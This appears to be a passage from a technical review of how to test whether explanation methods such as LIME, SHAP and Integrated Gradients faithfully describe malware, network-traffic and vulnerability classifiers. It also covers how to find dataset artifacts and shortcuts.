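The randomization check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* changes the model instead of the input. A researcher explains some predictions, replaces the trained weights with random ones, explains the same inputs again and compares the two sets of explanations. The researcher can randomize the whole network at once, layer by layer, or in a single layer only. The weights contain what the model has learned, so an explanation that stays the same after they are randomized does not describe the model.

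A second version retrains the model on shuffled labels. This also works for classifiers without layers, such as random forests. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, describes both versions and notes that Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that resemble edge detectors, do not depend on the model's parameters. The "explainer" that prints the analysts' list would fail these tests for the same reason.

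Passing the check proves much less than failing it, because an explainer that used the weights only to seed a random number generator would pass.

The result also depends on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the check with pictures that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now passed, as did the plain gradient. The results probably differ because an ordinary picture has one obvious object, which many methods highlight whether or not the model has learned anything.

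Security data can have a similar problem. An Android app may have only a few dozen of the thousands of features a classifier uses. Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline assigns zero attribution to absent features, so its top features for the trained and scrambled models come from the same small group and may overlap a lot. On invoice_viewer.exe, which has four of the five features, the top four by absolute attribution would be the same for any nonzero weights. The overlap expected by chance should therefore be calculated from the features present in the file.

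### Six explainers on four security systems

Warnecke and colleagues made the first broad comparison of explainers on security classifiers. They rebuilt four published systems, all of them neural networks:

- Drebin+, which detects Android malware from features such as an app's requested permissions, its network addresses and suspicious calls to Android's programming interface
- Mimicus+, which detects malicious PDF files from 135 features
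- DAMD, which detects Android malware from raw sequences of instructions, up to about 520,000 per app
- VulDeePecker, which detects vulnerabilities in snippets of C and C++ code with up to 50 tokens

Three of the six explainers are black-box methods: LIME, SHAP and LEMNA. LEMNA resembles LIME but fits a mixture of linear models, and its developers designed it for security. The other three need access to the network: the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the layers while keeping its total constant.

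How the researchers deleted a feature depended on the system. For the apps and PDF files described by features, they set the feature to zero. In DAMD they replaced an instruction with one that does nothing, and in VulDeePecker a token with a vector of zeros. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

| Explainer | Drebin+ | Mimicus+ | DAMD | VulDeePecker | Average |
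|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.446 | 0.206 | 0.499 | 0.574 | 0.431 |
| LRP | 0.474 | 0.213 | 0.504 | 0.625 | 0.454 |
| LIME | 0.580 | 0.257 | 0.919 | 0.571 | 0.582 |
| Plain gradient | 0.472 | 0.213 | 0.858 | 0.856 | 0.600 |
| LEMNA | 0.656 | 0.405 | 0.983 | 0.764 | 0.702 |
| SHAP | 0.891 | 0.565 | 0.966 | 0.869 | 0.823 |

Integrated Gradients and LRP did best on average, and on DAMD they were the only methods whose top features had much effect on the classifier. On VulDeePecker, LIME did as well as Integrated Gradients. The comparison doesn't include a random ordering of features, so it doesn't show whether the weaker methods are better than chance.

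One code snippet shows why the researchers wanted a test that doesn't rely on expert opinion. It copies 100 characters into a buffer with room for 50. Integrated Gradients highlights the call that fills the source buffer. LIME highlights the call that does the faulty copying, and treats the call that fills the source buffer as evidence against a vulnerability. A programmer would probably prefer LIME's explanation, but that preference is not evidence of what the network used to classify the code.

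Warnecke and colleagues also ran each explainer three times on the same inputs and measured how much the top features overlapped between runs, using the top 50 for DAMD and the top 10 elsewhere.

| Explainer | Drebin+ | Mimicus+ | DAMD | VulDeePecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| LEMNA | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| SHAP | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| Plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, LRP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

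The black-box methods never reach 0.5, so more than half of an analyst's list would typically change if the same explainer ran again on the same file. A list that changes on every run can't accurately describe an unchanged model. The gradient methods and LRP score 1 because they don't use random sampling. That doesn't show they are faithful, since an explainer that returned the same fixed list for every file would also score 1.

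Some of the instability probably comes from the settings. LIME and LEMNA used 500 altered copies per input, which is very few for estimating the effects of thousands of features. A larger sample should give steadier lists but would take more computing time, and LEMNA already needed about an hour for the largest app in DAMD.

The black-box methods also had trouble explaining benign verdicts. They learn from altered copies of an app that receive a different verdict, but switching features off seldom makes a harmless app look malicious. Only 31% of the benign apps in Drebin+ had at least 5% of their altered copies receive the opposite verdict. For many of the others, the explanation was empty or meaningless.

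Warnecke and colleagues recommend Integrated Gradients and LRP, which they used to find artifacts in the datasets. For auditors who can't see inside a model, they suggest training a copy on its outputs and explaining the copy. The top ten features of such copies overlapped with the original's by about 0.7 on Drebin+ and 0.55 on Mimicus+. The overlap was higher than with black-box methods, but a third to a half of the list would still differ.

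### Five explainers without a consensus

Fan and colleagues tested LIME, SHAP, LEMNA and two methods that produce rules, Anchor and LORE, on random forests that detect Android malware or identify its family. A rule might be that the app can send text messages and doesn't read the phone's network type. The average overlap between the explainers' lists of features for the same app and forest was below 0.3 on every dataset. For one app, LIME counted the permission to read text messages as evidence that the app was malicious, while SHAP counted it as evidence against that.

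The low overlap is partly due to the measure. LORE's rules for malware detection have only about three conditions, and a list of three can overlap with a list of 20 by at most 2 × 3 / (3 + 20), or 0.26. But the overlap is also below 0.3 for lists of five, where this limit is much higher.

The forests used 295 features, all from FeatureSmith, the list that served as expert knowledge. The explanations therefore included only features that experts had connected with malware, so they could all look plausible to an analyst even though they contradicted one another.

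The researchers then compared the explainers in three ways. To measure stability, they trained four nearly identical forests with 98 to 101 trees and compared the explanations of the same app. LIME and SHAP scored about 0.85, and LEMNA stayed below 0.4. LIME and SHAP did much better here than in the study by Warnecke and colleagues, perhaps because 295 features are easier to sample than thousands.

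The robustness score was the similarity of explanations within a malware family minus the similarity between families. On one dataset, LIME scored 0.61 and LEMNA 0.14. However, this score assumes that a forest uses the same evidence for every member of a family. An explainer that printed one fixed list of features for each family would score extremely well.

Only the third measure, effectiveness, tests faithfulness. It flips the values of the top $k$ features and records how often the verdict changes. Unlike deletion, flipping can also test absent features. On invoice_viewer.exe, it would add a valid signature and lower the score by 2, so SHAP would get credit for listing that feature. LIME was the most effective explainer in both tasks and LEMNA the least. The ranking of the others differed between tasks, with LORE second in malware detection but fourth in family identification.

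LIME was the best black-box method in both studies. SHAP was the worst in one and ranked second for family identification in the other, so its faithfulness on one classifier does little to predict its faithfulness on another.

### When random deletion wins

He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, deleted 20% of the tokens from a snippet of code that a classifier had correctly labeled vulnerable with full confidence. Deleting the tokens that the plain gradient ranked highest lowered the classifier's confidence by 72.33%. Deleting those that Integrated Gradients ranked highest lowered it by 72.39%, although the two sets of tokens were very different. Deleting random tokens lowered it by 88.13%.

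He and colleagues call this random dominance. They think it happens because deletion creates inputs unlike anything in the training data. Code missing a fifth of its tokens is no longer valid code, and the classifier's score for it may reflect the damage more than the loss of important evidence. They tested this explanation on small photographs with a detector of unusual inputs, which flagged 10% of the original test pictures, 64% of the pictures without their top features, and more than 99.9% of those with only the top features on a black background. Sufficiency tests, which keep only the selected features, may therefore be even less reliable than deletion tests.

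A single snippet and a single random draw would prove little, but He and colleagues also found random dominance, where random deletion beats most explainers, across their more complex image datasets. The effect was milder in the security tasks but still noticeable for DAMD and VulDeePecker. They also found that deletion can turn a malicious sample into a benign one much more easily than the reverse, which fits the problems that Warnecke and colleagues had with benign apps.

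He et al. conclude that the test is at fault, since a random choice can never be a good explanation. They are right about random choices, but the explainers could be at fault as well. If an explanation is supposed to list the features whose deletion would lower the score most, and random deletion lowers it more on average, then the explanation is wrong about deletion. The result does not show whether it is also wrong about the intact file, which is usually what an analyst wants to know.

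To repair the test, some researchers retrain the model without the deleted features, so that the altered inputs are no longer unusual. But He and colleagues point out that the retrained model may stay accurate by using weaker clues that remain. Sun describes a gentler version of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that perturbs a token's internal representation instead of removing the token. Tests on malware would probably improve if they replaced a feature with its value from a real benign program, and replaced related features, such as packing and high entropy, together.

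### Following a planted trigger

He et al. propose three tests that avoid deletion. Two plant a trigger, a pattern that makes the model output a verdict chosen in advance. The researchers know where the trigger is and how strongly the model responds to it, so they can check whether the explanation matches both.

The first test works like this:

1. Add the trigger to some of the training samples and give them the chosen label.
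2. Continue training the model on this data and save a copy at regular intervals.
3. Show each saved copy the same inputs with the trigger, and record the probability of the chosen label.
4. Explain each copy's verdict, take the top 10% of features, and record what share of the trigger they cover.
5. Correlate the two series.

As the model learns the trigger, a faithful explainer should assign it increasing importance. In He and colleagues' example, the model is an image classifier and the trigger is a white square in the corner of the picture.

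| Test | What changes | What should change with it | Correlations in the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolving model with backdoor | the model, as it learns the trigger | share of the trigger in the top features | plain gradient 0.979, LIME 0.607 |
| Partial trigger | the input, which contains 10% to 100% of the trigger | share of the trigger in the top features | Integrated Gradients 0.948, plain gradient −0.880 |
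| Evolving model | the model during ordinary training, without a trigger | how much the top features change between copies | plain gradient 0.814, SHAP 0.286 |

The plain gradient gets the highest correlation in the first example and a strongly negative one in the second, so one trend test is not enough to show that an explainer is faithful. He et al. average all three.

On the simplest image dataset, of handwritten digits, the trend tests favored the same explainers as the older deletion-style tests. This agreement is reassuring because deletion seemed to work properly on that dataset. On the harder datasets, the trend tests could still distinguish between the explainers, while the deletion-style tests hardly could.

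The security triggers were a combination of four features (PDF files), 20 instructions that do nothing (Android apps), and a loop that never runs (source code). Each made the model classify a malicious or vulnerable sample as normal.

On PDF files, the best averages were 0.66 for the plain gradient and 0.63 for SG-SQ-IG, a variant of Integrated Gradients that averages squared values over noisy copies of the input. Ordinary Integrated Gradients did not do well, although it had the best deletion result on PDF files in Warnecke and colleagues' study. On source code, Integrated Gradients had the best average, but it was only 0.45, a small correlation on the scale He and colleagues use. They recommend SG-SQ-IG as the most consistent method overall, but squaring removes the sign, so its explanations can't separate evidence of malice from evidence against it.

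The correlations are fairly imprecise. He and colleagues consider five to ten saved copies of the model sufficient, but with ten independent points, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.607 would run from about −0.04 to 0.89. Correlation also ignores scale, so an explainer whose top features cover 1% of the trigger at first and 3% at the end could get a perfect score if the increase keeps pace with changes in the model. The test without a trigger is the easiest to pass, because almost any list of features that depends on the weights will stabilize when the weights do.

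### Is a trigger like a natural feature?

He et al. choose triggers that a model learns easily, preferably with a constant position, size and pattern. Most evidence of malice is instead spread over many features, overlaps with other evidence and depends on context, as packing does. Finding a planted trigger therefore shows only that an explainer can find one strong, isolated clue, which is much easier than finding most evidence of malice.

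The closest naturally occurring equivalent of a trigger is an artifact, such as the linker version in the toy detector or the string "QQSV" that Mohammed and Zhang found. Trend tests are therefore most relevant when a developer wants an explainer that will reveal shortcuts. They are weaker evidence that an explainer will correctly describe a model that combines 50 weak signals.

An experiment with photographs supports this use. He and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes in front of a coast and cats in a bedroom. It correctly classified 90% of the backgrounds shown without an object but only 58% of the objects shown without a background, so it clearly relied on the background. SG-SQ-IG had done better than Integrated Gradients in the trend tests on this model, and its explanations also matched the background much more closely (a similarity of 0.81 against 0.25). The researchers did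 not plant a trigger to create this shortcut, but they did arrange the pictures. The experiment covered only one model and two explainers, and the clue the model relied on was again an artifact.

Planting a trigger also changes the model. The first two tests therefore evaluate explanations of a backdoored copy, and applying their results to the original model requires assuming that the explainer works equally well on both.

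### Can explanations be compared with human reasoning yet?

He et al. argue that it is too early to assess explanations against human cognition, because explainers cannot yet show precisely what a model has learned. They add that such comparisons assume models and people think alike. They would first select a faithful explainer, then use it to correct the model, and only then expect explanations, models and people to agree.

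This is a good argument against choosing explainers by their agreement with experts, but not against making the comparison at all, since a mismatch can still show developers what to repair. He and colleagues make such a comparison themselves in one case study, where they praise Integrated Gradients for highlighting a risky copying function and its variables, and fault SHAP for highlighting a data type and a closing bracket. This is a judgment of plausibility, because the network might really have relied on the bracket.

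The tests described so far also assume that nobody is tampering with the explanations. Nadeem and colleagues note that an adversary can attack the explainer itself and alter its explanations, which can make them look right when they are not.

### How far the tests agree

Recent work mostly finds that faithfulness tests agree poorly with one another. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, shows that deletion, insertion (which restores features instead of removing them) and two other tests rank explainers of image classifiers differently. It also cites a deliberately absurd explainer, Fake-CAM, that outperformed leading methods on existing metrics. Sarpong and Commey report earlier findings that one metric's highest-ranked explainer is often another's lowest. They advise researchers to use several metrics and publish the disagreements.

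Disagreement is also common for written explanations. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two faithfulness metrics to explanations that four language models wrote for their answers to commonsense questions. The metrics gave opposite results for 48% of the explanations on average, ranging from 36% to 54% across models. Sun trained language models to score better on one metric, but their scores on others did not consistently improve. This suggests that the metrics measure different things.

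*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* explains how this can happen even if every metric works as intended. Its example is a model with four features and a score of 20. Deleting each feature on its own lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1, respectively. Deleting the last two together lowers it by 19, because each can largely make up for the loss of the other. The paper then compares three explanations by sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the score change predicted by the attributions and the actual change, here after deleting single features.

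| Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | first and second | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | second and third | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | third and fourth | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one metric. The first perfectly predicts the effect of deleting any single feature but scores worst on the other two metrics. The results differ because the metrics measure different properties, not because of measurement error. The paper argues that a list of features doesn't indicate which property it captures, so the choice of metric has to depend on the list's intended use.

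In security, the intended use of an explanation often suggests which faithfulness test to choose. Comprehensiveness suits an analyst who wants to know which evidence an attacker would have to remove to escape detection. Someone who wants to block every file with the same few features needs sufficiency, because the blocking rule will check only those features. For a developer who wants to know how much the linker version contributes to the score, infidelity and faithfulness correlation are suitable because they measure how well attributions predict changes in the score.

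The choice of test doesn't solve the problem of unrealistic inputs, and none of these recent comparisons of metrics used security classifiers. The closest evidence comes from PDF files, where Integrated Gradients did best in a deletion test but poorly in the trend tests. A security team would have reached opposite conclusions about the method depending on which result it relied on.

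## Finding out why explanation and expert disagree

Suppose an explainer ranks the linker version first for invoice_viewer.exe, but an analyst expected the top feature to be the imports used for code injection. The explainer may be unfaithful, or the classifier may encode the evidence in a form the analyst doesn't recognize. Alternatively, the classifier may rely on an artifact, or the linker version may be a real sign of malice that the analyst overlooked. The right repair depends on the cause, and if the analyst overlooked something, the classifier may need no repair.

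### Four tests, from cheap to expensive

| Test | How to apply it to the linker version | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness test | Replace the value in the classifier's input and compare the change in score with the attribution. | If the score hardly moves, the explainer is probably unfaithful. |
| Tracing the feature to the raw sample | Find the bytes that the value came from and show them to the analyst. | If the analyst now recognizes relevant evidence, the encoding caused the disagreement. |
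| Changing the suspected feature | Rebuild the same program with another linker, then rerun the feature extraction and the classifier. | If the verdict changes although the program does the same thing, the model may rely on an artifact. |
| New data without the artifact | Collect malware and harmless programs from other sources. | If the linker version no longer predicts the label and the classifier fails, it was an artifact. If it still predicts the label, the analyst may have overlooked a real signal. |

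The third test alone can't distinguish an artifact from an overlooked signal. In the malware game, some malicious programs hid executables among their resources. An attacker could hide the executable elsewhere, which might change the verdict without changing what the program does, even though the hidden executable was real evidence. Settling such a case requires new data.

Accuracy on an ordinary test set isn't enough to show whether a model relies on spurious correlations. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that test data often contains the same spurious correlations as the training data. Finding an artifact in the data isn't enough either, because a model may use only some of the artifacts present. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, therefore looks for artifacts first and tests the model's reliance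 on them separately.

### Tracing features to the raw sample

Warnecke and colleagues traced features this way for DAMD, a network that detects Android malware from raw instructions. For malware of the GoldDream family, the top features were instructions such as "move-result-object" and "array-length", which no analyst would list as evidence of malice. But the instructions came from a method that intercepts text messages and phone calls and saves the information to files that the malware later sends to a server. An analyst would have pointed to the same method, so the explanation differed from an analyst's only in the terms it used.

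Tracing is practical only when the explanation is short. For one GoldDream app, LRP assigned a relevance above a modest threshold to 14 features, and LEMNA to 2,048. The same sequence of instructions occurred in every GoldDream sample, so the network may have memorized this family's code without learning what spying code generally looks like. Rewriting the method with different instructions that do the same job would test this.

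With VulDeePecker, tracing shows that the network lacks evidence the expert has. In the snippet that copies 100 characters into a buffer with room for 50, a programmer compares the two numbers. VulDeePecker replaces numbers with placeholders, and here both the 50 and the 100 become "INT0". Its 50-token limit also removes most of the line that creates the smaller buffer. An analyst who sees "INT0" highlighted may think the network used the buffer sizes, but its input didn't show that one was larger than the other, so its correct classification must have had another basis.

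Many of the highlighted tokens were semicolons, brackets and equals signs. Warnecke and colleagues take this as a sign that the network overfits its training data, and suggest using longer snippets and cleaner data. They may well be right, but they inferred this from the explanations, in which neighboring tokens mostly received similar attributions. A bracket may therefore be highlighted only because it stands next to a risky call. Adding redundant brackets to the code and classifying it again would help show whether the network relies on the brackets themselves.

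### Trailers, paper sizes and touchscreens

Warnecke and colleagues also found suspicious features in explanations of Mimicus+, the detector of malicious PDF files. One is the number of trailers, the sections that help a program locate the document's contents, and another is the number of boxes in US letter size. The researchers could hardly relate either feature to security and considered both artifacts.

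They also report how often the top features occur in the dataset of 5,000 malicious and 5,000 benign files. The detector receives each feature as a yes-or-no value. The last column below shows how many files a rule using only that feature would classify correctly.

| Feature present | Malicious files | Benign files | Accuracy of the feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 88.0% | 6.0% | 91% |
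| Fonts (a sign of a benign file) | 20.8% | 98.4% | 89% |
| Time zone in the creation date | 99.9% | 85.5% | 57% |
| Trailer | 97.7% | 89.3% | 54% |
| Average position of pages | 100.0% | 100.0% | 50% |

These figures cast doubt on the idea that the trailer is an artifact, because an artifact would predict the label and the presence of a trailer hardly does. The page-position feature is present in every file, so it can't predict anything, yet it is among the top features for malicious verdicts. The likely reason is the all-zero baseline, which allows Integrated Gradients to assign importance to features that practically every PDF has. Removing the trailers from the training data might therefore achieve very little. Letter-sized boxes could be a real artifact if the benign and malicious files came from different countries, but the researchers don't report how often these boxes occur.

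Fonts may be a signal that experts overlook. A PDF without fonts probably has no text, which makes sense for a file whose only purpose is to attack the reader's computer. But the pattern could also come from how someone collected the benign files, and we can't tell which explanation is right from the frequencies alone.

The touchscreen feature in Drebin+, the other Android detector, raises similar doubts. Explanations of several benign apps listed the touchscreen, an entry in the phone's app launcher and permission to use the internet, all of which are also common in malicious apps. Warnecke and colleagues conclude that together they form an artifact. A combination can predict the label even when its parts don't, but the researchers don't report how often this one occurs in each class or how removing it affects the verdict. The deletion tests had shown that the top features mattered on average,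 which is only weak evidence about these three. The explanations of malicious apps made more sense and included permission to send text messages, which malware uses to run up charges with premium services.

A feature can be plausible and influential and still leave a detector open to evasion, as JavaScript does in PDF malware detection. Attackers often use JavaScript in malicious PDFs, so an analyst would approve of an explanation that lists it. It also dominates the explanations of malicious verdicts. But 12% of the malicious files have no JavaScript, and Warnecke and colleagues point out that an attacker could avoid or disguise it. They call the network's reliance on so few indicators unsatisfying from a security perspective. They did not try to evade the detector, so it's unclear how often this would work, but neither a high agreement score nor a good deletion curve would have revealed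 the weakness.

### Changing the suspected feature

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, define a score for a model's reliance on a suspected feature $c$. They take inputs without the feature that the model does not assign to class $j$, add the feature, and count how many the model now assigns to $j$:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\bigl(f(x \text{ with } c) = j \mid f(x) \neq j\bigr)$$

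In their experiments with images, a model that scored above 0.85 counted as relying on the feature, and one that scored below 0.1 counted as not relying on it.

The invented malware detector falls between these limits. If its five features are independent and as common as in the training data, adding linker version 2.25 to files without it changes 33% of the benign verdicts to malicious. The rest stay benign because those files have too little other evidence of malware. Removing the linker version from flagged files changes every verdict to benign, because the other features contribute at most 3.5 points, which is not enough to overcome the constant of −4. A test should therefore add the feature to some samples and remove it from others.

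Someone has to suspect a feature before testing it. Adebayo and colleagues found that explanations could reveal a visible artifact, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray, if people knew what to look for. Without that knowledge, none of the methods helped participants in their study detect it. Attributions also sometimes pointed to an artifact the model did not use. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more favorable assessment of some explainers, but suspicions still need to be tested.

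Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025) did not take this step in *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*. They applied Integrated Gradients to two networks that read the raw bytes of Windows programs, using 210 malicious and 210 harmless files. For the harmless files, 26% of the attribution in one network and 41% in the other fell on slack bytes, the unused space that a compiler leaves between sections of a program. (The shares are based on squared attributions.) Perasso and colleagues treat any attribution there as confirmation that the model uses these bytes. This would be easy to test by overwriting the bytes, which should not affect what the program does. All the harmless files came from the Windows system folder, so the shares may differ for other software.

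### New data without the artifact

An Android experiment in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) shows how much an artifact can affect a classifier's measured performance. Datasets of Android apps often combine benign apps from Google Play with malware from Chinese app stores. The researchers trained a classifier on such a mixture and found play.google.com among its five strongest signs of a benign app, so it had apparently learned to recognize the store. When they retrained it with both benign and malicious apps from Google Play, the share of malware it detected fell from 96% to 85%. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because benign apps outnumbered malware ten to one. Some of the drop in detection may have occurred because malware that gets into Google Play is harder to detect.

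Gwak, Wakodikar and colleagues (2023), in *Debugging Malware Classification Models Based on Event Logs with Explainable AI*, found data-collection artifacts behind features that looked reasonable. Their random forest classified programs by the events that Windows logged while they ran, and it was right every time. SHAP showed that it relied on file and registry activity, which an analyst would also examine. But the benign programs in the test set appeared to have no file or registry activity, which is impossible for software such as Microsoft Word. These programs had produced events faster than the logging system could save them, and the classifier was using the missing entries to identify benign programs.

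After Gwak and colleagues collected the benign logs again, accuracy was 99.6%. That may still be too high, because the malware had run in a virtual machine and the benign programs on ordinary computers, and the researchers don't mention collecting new malware logs. In a second dataset, of PowerShell scripts, they removed this kind of difference by running both classes in the same range of environments, and accuracy fell from 100% to 85%. Before the change, one file operation occurred an average of 79 times per benign script and 1.5 times per malicious script. Afterwards, the averages were 4.4 and 6.4.

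Gwak and colleagues also found labels that were probably wrong. One "malicious" script only printed a sentence. Another cleared the computer's event logs, which attackers do to hide their traces but administrators also do for routine maintenance. For the second script, SHAP listed only features that suggested it was harmless, and a reader could easily have blamed the model rather than the label. They removed such scripts from the training data. These errors concern whole samples, though, and clear cases of experts overlooking a real feature are harder to find.

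Whether a feature is an artifact also depends on where the classifier will run. *Bias in the Shadows* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied 19 datasets of encrypted network traffic. They argue that the server name in a connection request can be a valid signal for identifying an app but a fragile one for detecting malware, because attackers can change it. In controlled industrial networks, they would accept some features that don't work elsewhere. New data should therefore come from the kind of network or computer where the classifier will run.

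### Decision trees that imitate a classifier

Explanations of single samples make it hard to notice a shortcut that runs through a whole dataset. TRUSTEE, which Mohammed and Zhang used for their malware classifiers, describes the entire model with one small decision tree. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, developed it for network classifiers. It works as follows:

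1. Run the classifier on its training data and use its verdicts, in place of the true labels, as the answers the tree has to learn.
2. Draw a random sample, train a tree on part of it, and find the remaining cases where the tree and the classifier disagree. Add these to the data again with the classifier's verdicts, and repeat about 50 times.
3. Keep the tree that agrees best with the classifier, and prune it to the few branches that cover the most samples.
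4. Repeat the whole process about ten times and choose the tree that agrees most with the others.

Jacobs and colleagues applied it to a published neural network that distinguished VPN traffic from other traffic almost perfectly. The network reads the first 784 bytes of each recorded session. The extracted tree used only bytes 43, 47 and 49, and it reproduced all the network's classifications on the test data.

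The tree first tests whether byte 49 is at most 17. A byte number means nothing to an expert, so the researchers looked at the recordings. Each sample begins with 40 bytes of information about the recording. In the non-VPN samples, an Ethernet header comes next, with the hardware addresses of the two machines. About 90% of the VPN samples lack this header and continue directly with the IP header, so the same byte number refers to different things in the two classes. In most VPN samples, byte 49 is the protocol number, which is 6 for TCP and 17 for UDP. In the other samples, it is part of the sender's hardware address and usually larger than 17.

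The researchers recognized the shortcut because they knew how network recordings are structured. Knowing about VPNs would not have been enough. If an explanation had labeled byte 49 "IP protocol", an analyst might even have found the explanation plausible. This case involves both a confusing encoding and an artifact, so it makes sense to keep looking for other causes after finding one.

### How well does the tree represent the model?

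TRUSTEE measures fidelity as the F1 score between the tree's classifications and the model's. Jacobs and colleagues also tested whether the trees predict what the models do in new situations.

| Task | Fidelity | What the tree suggests | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting VPN traffic | 1.00 | Changing three bytes should make VPN samples look like other traffic. | Its F1 score stayed at 0.955. |
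| Detecting Heartbleed attacks | 0.99 | Very large server responses are enough to identify an attack. | It missed all 1,000 new attacks, whose responses were about as large. |
| Detecting port scans | 0.99 | A missing second packet identifies a scan. | It missed 86% of scans on a campus network, most of which had a second packet. |

The tree accurately reflected what the network relied on only in the last case. The VPN network could also use other shortcuts. Its F1 score dropped to 0.86 when the researchers altered bytes 32 to 63, and to 0.40 when they altered the first 128 bytes. They were right that the network relied on shortcuts, but it did not need the three bytes in the tree.

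If changing a feature that the explainer marked as important has no effect on the classifier's output, the explainer may be wrong, or the classifier may be using a related feature as a substitute. Changing related features together helps to distinguish these two cases.

Heartbleed is a flaw that lets an attacker obtain extra data from a server's memory, so large responses are a sensible sign of an attack. But in the training data, the attackers also left their connections open, which produced long pauses. For the new attacks, Jacobs and colleagues closed the connections and kept the packet sizes. They conclude that the random forest had overfitted. The tree had also left out something important, since its rule about large responses should have caught the new attacks. The forest probably relied on timing as well, and the tree could match the forest's predictions on the original data without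 using timing.

The campus network is a less precise test because it differed from the training data in many ways. The classifier's average F1 score there was 0.28, and it recognized none of the denial-of-service attacks. These results show that the model does not transfer well, but not which feature is responsible. The port scans are an exception because the researchers could trace the failure to the second packet.

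High fidelity on a dataset is much weaker than equivalence, which requires the tree and the model to agree on every possible input. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, cites a method that converts a random forest into a single, exactly equivalent tree. Such a tree would often be too large to read. Even TRUSTEE's unpruned tree for the Heartbleed forest had 899 nodes, and the researchers cut it to its top three branches to make it readable. In a few of 50 runs, TRUSTEE also produced a tree that agreed with the others on only about 80% of samples. A TRUSTEE tree is therefore best used as a list of suspected features to test.

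### Training models toward the experts' evidence

Once a team finds an artifact, it can remove it from the data, collect better data or change how it trains the model. Explanation-guided learning takes the last approach and penalizes the model when its explanations don't match human-marked evidence:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{explanation}}$$

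The number $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the explanations. A variant uses the human marks to alter the training examples and leaves the explanations alone.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested whether such training changes what a model relies on, using images rather than security data. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and added a shortcut, either a colored patch, a particular kind of background or a tint over the whole image. They used the outline of the clothing as the human-marked evidence. They measured resistance to shortcuts on test images in which the shortcut no longer matched the clothing.

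| Training method | Plausibility (attribution on the clothing) | Accuracy without the shortcut | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalize or realign attributions | up to 14 points higher on average | up to 1.6 points higher on average | higher in some cases, mostly for gradient methods |
| Add images that show only the clothing | smaller gains | up to 4.8 points higher on average | often lower |

The accuracy gains are probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose $\lambda$ by accuracy on the same test images. The fidelity column covers only the convolutional network, one of the two models they tested, and the results for the other differed somewhat. But the three properties clearly did not all improve together. When the background matched the clothing in 95% of training images, adding clothing-only images made the model more accurate when the shortcut was absent and more reliant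 on the clothing, yet fidelity fell for all six explainers.

Training explanations to match human marks can lower their fidelity, because the original explanations accurately highlighted the shortcut the model relied on. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that, in at least one case, training shifted the explanations toward the clothing faster than it shifted the model. Agreement with human marks is no longer a useful check after such training, because the training optimized it directly.

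The method may be harder to use in security. It worked best when the shortcut was separate from the clothing, and it helped less with the tint, which affected the whole image. Packing is like the tint because it changes much of the evidence in a file at once. The experts' marks may also be incomplete. If analysts had not marked a program's resources, training a detector to match their marks would teach it to ignore executables hidden there. A team should therefore rule out an overlooked signal before it trains a model to agree with its experts.

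## Checking whether vulnerability detectors are right for the right reason

When developers repair a vulnerability, they leave a record of where it was. Version-control software stores the repair as a commit, which lists the lines removed and added. Many vulnerabilities also have a CVE record, a public entry that describes the flaw and often links to the repair. BigVul, a public dataset, contains 10,900 vulnerable C and C++ functions collected this way from 348 projects. For malware, experts have to mark each file by hand. A reference for code is also more precise, since it can identify a single line of a function, while a malware expert might name "network traffic".

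Detectors need such a check because their accuracy can be misleading. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, trained simple classifiers only on how many times each word occurs in a function. These classifiers did about as well as state-of-the-art detectors, although word counts can't show whether a program checks a length before or after it copies the data.

### What a patch leaves out

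Bug-fixing commits often include other changes. *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (2020) estimates that only 22% to 38% of the changed lines help to fix the bug. Much of the rest is documentation and tests. In production code alone, at least 60% of the changed lines help to fix the bug.

A bigger problem is that a repair often leaves the dangerous line unchanged and adds a check before it. In *SBVUL*, Pinzger, Stengg and colleagues (2026) identified 380 statements that an attacker could exploit in 200 vulnerable functions. The patches changed only 37% of these statements, and in 113 of the functions they changed none. If the changed lines are used as the reference, a detector gets credit for pointing to where the check will be added but not for pointing to the dangerous line itself.

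The cause may also lie outside the function. Risse and colleagues found that, for more than 90% of the functions in popular datasets, it was impossible to tell from the function alone whether it was vulnerable. One such function divides by a number it receives from elsewhere and crashes if that number is zero. Whether the number can be zero depends on the code that calls the function. Risse and colleagues also cite a finding that, for about a quarter of vulnerabilities, the patch is in a different function from the code where the flaw takes effect.

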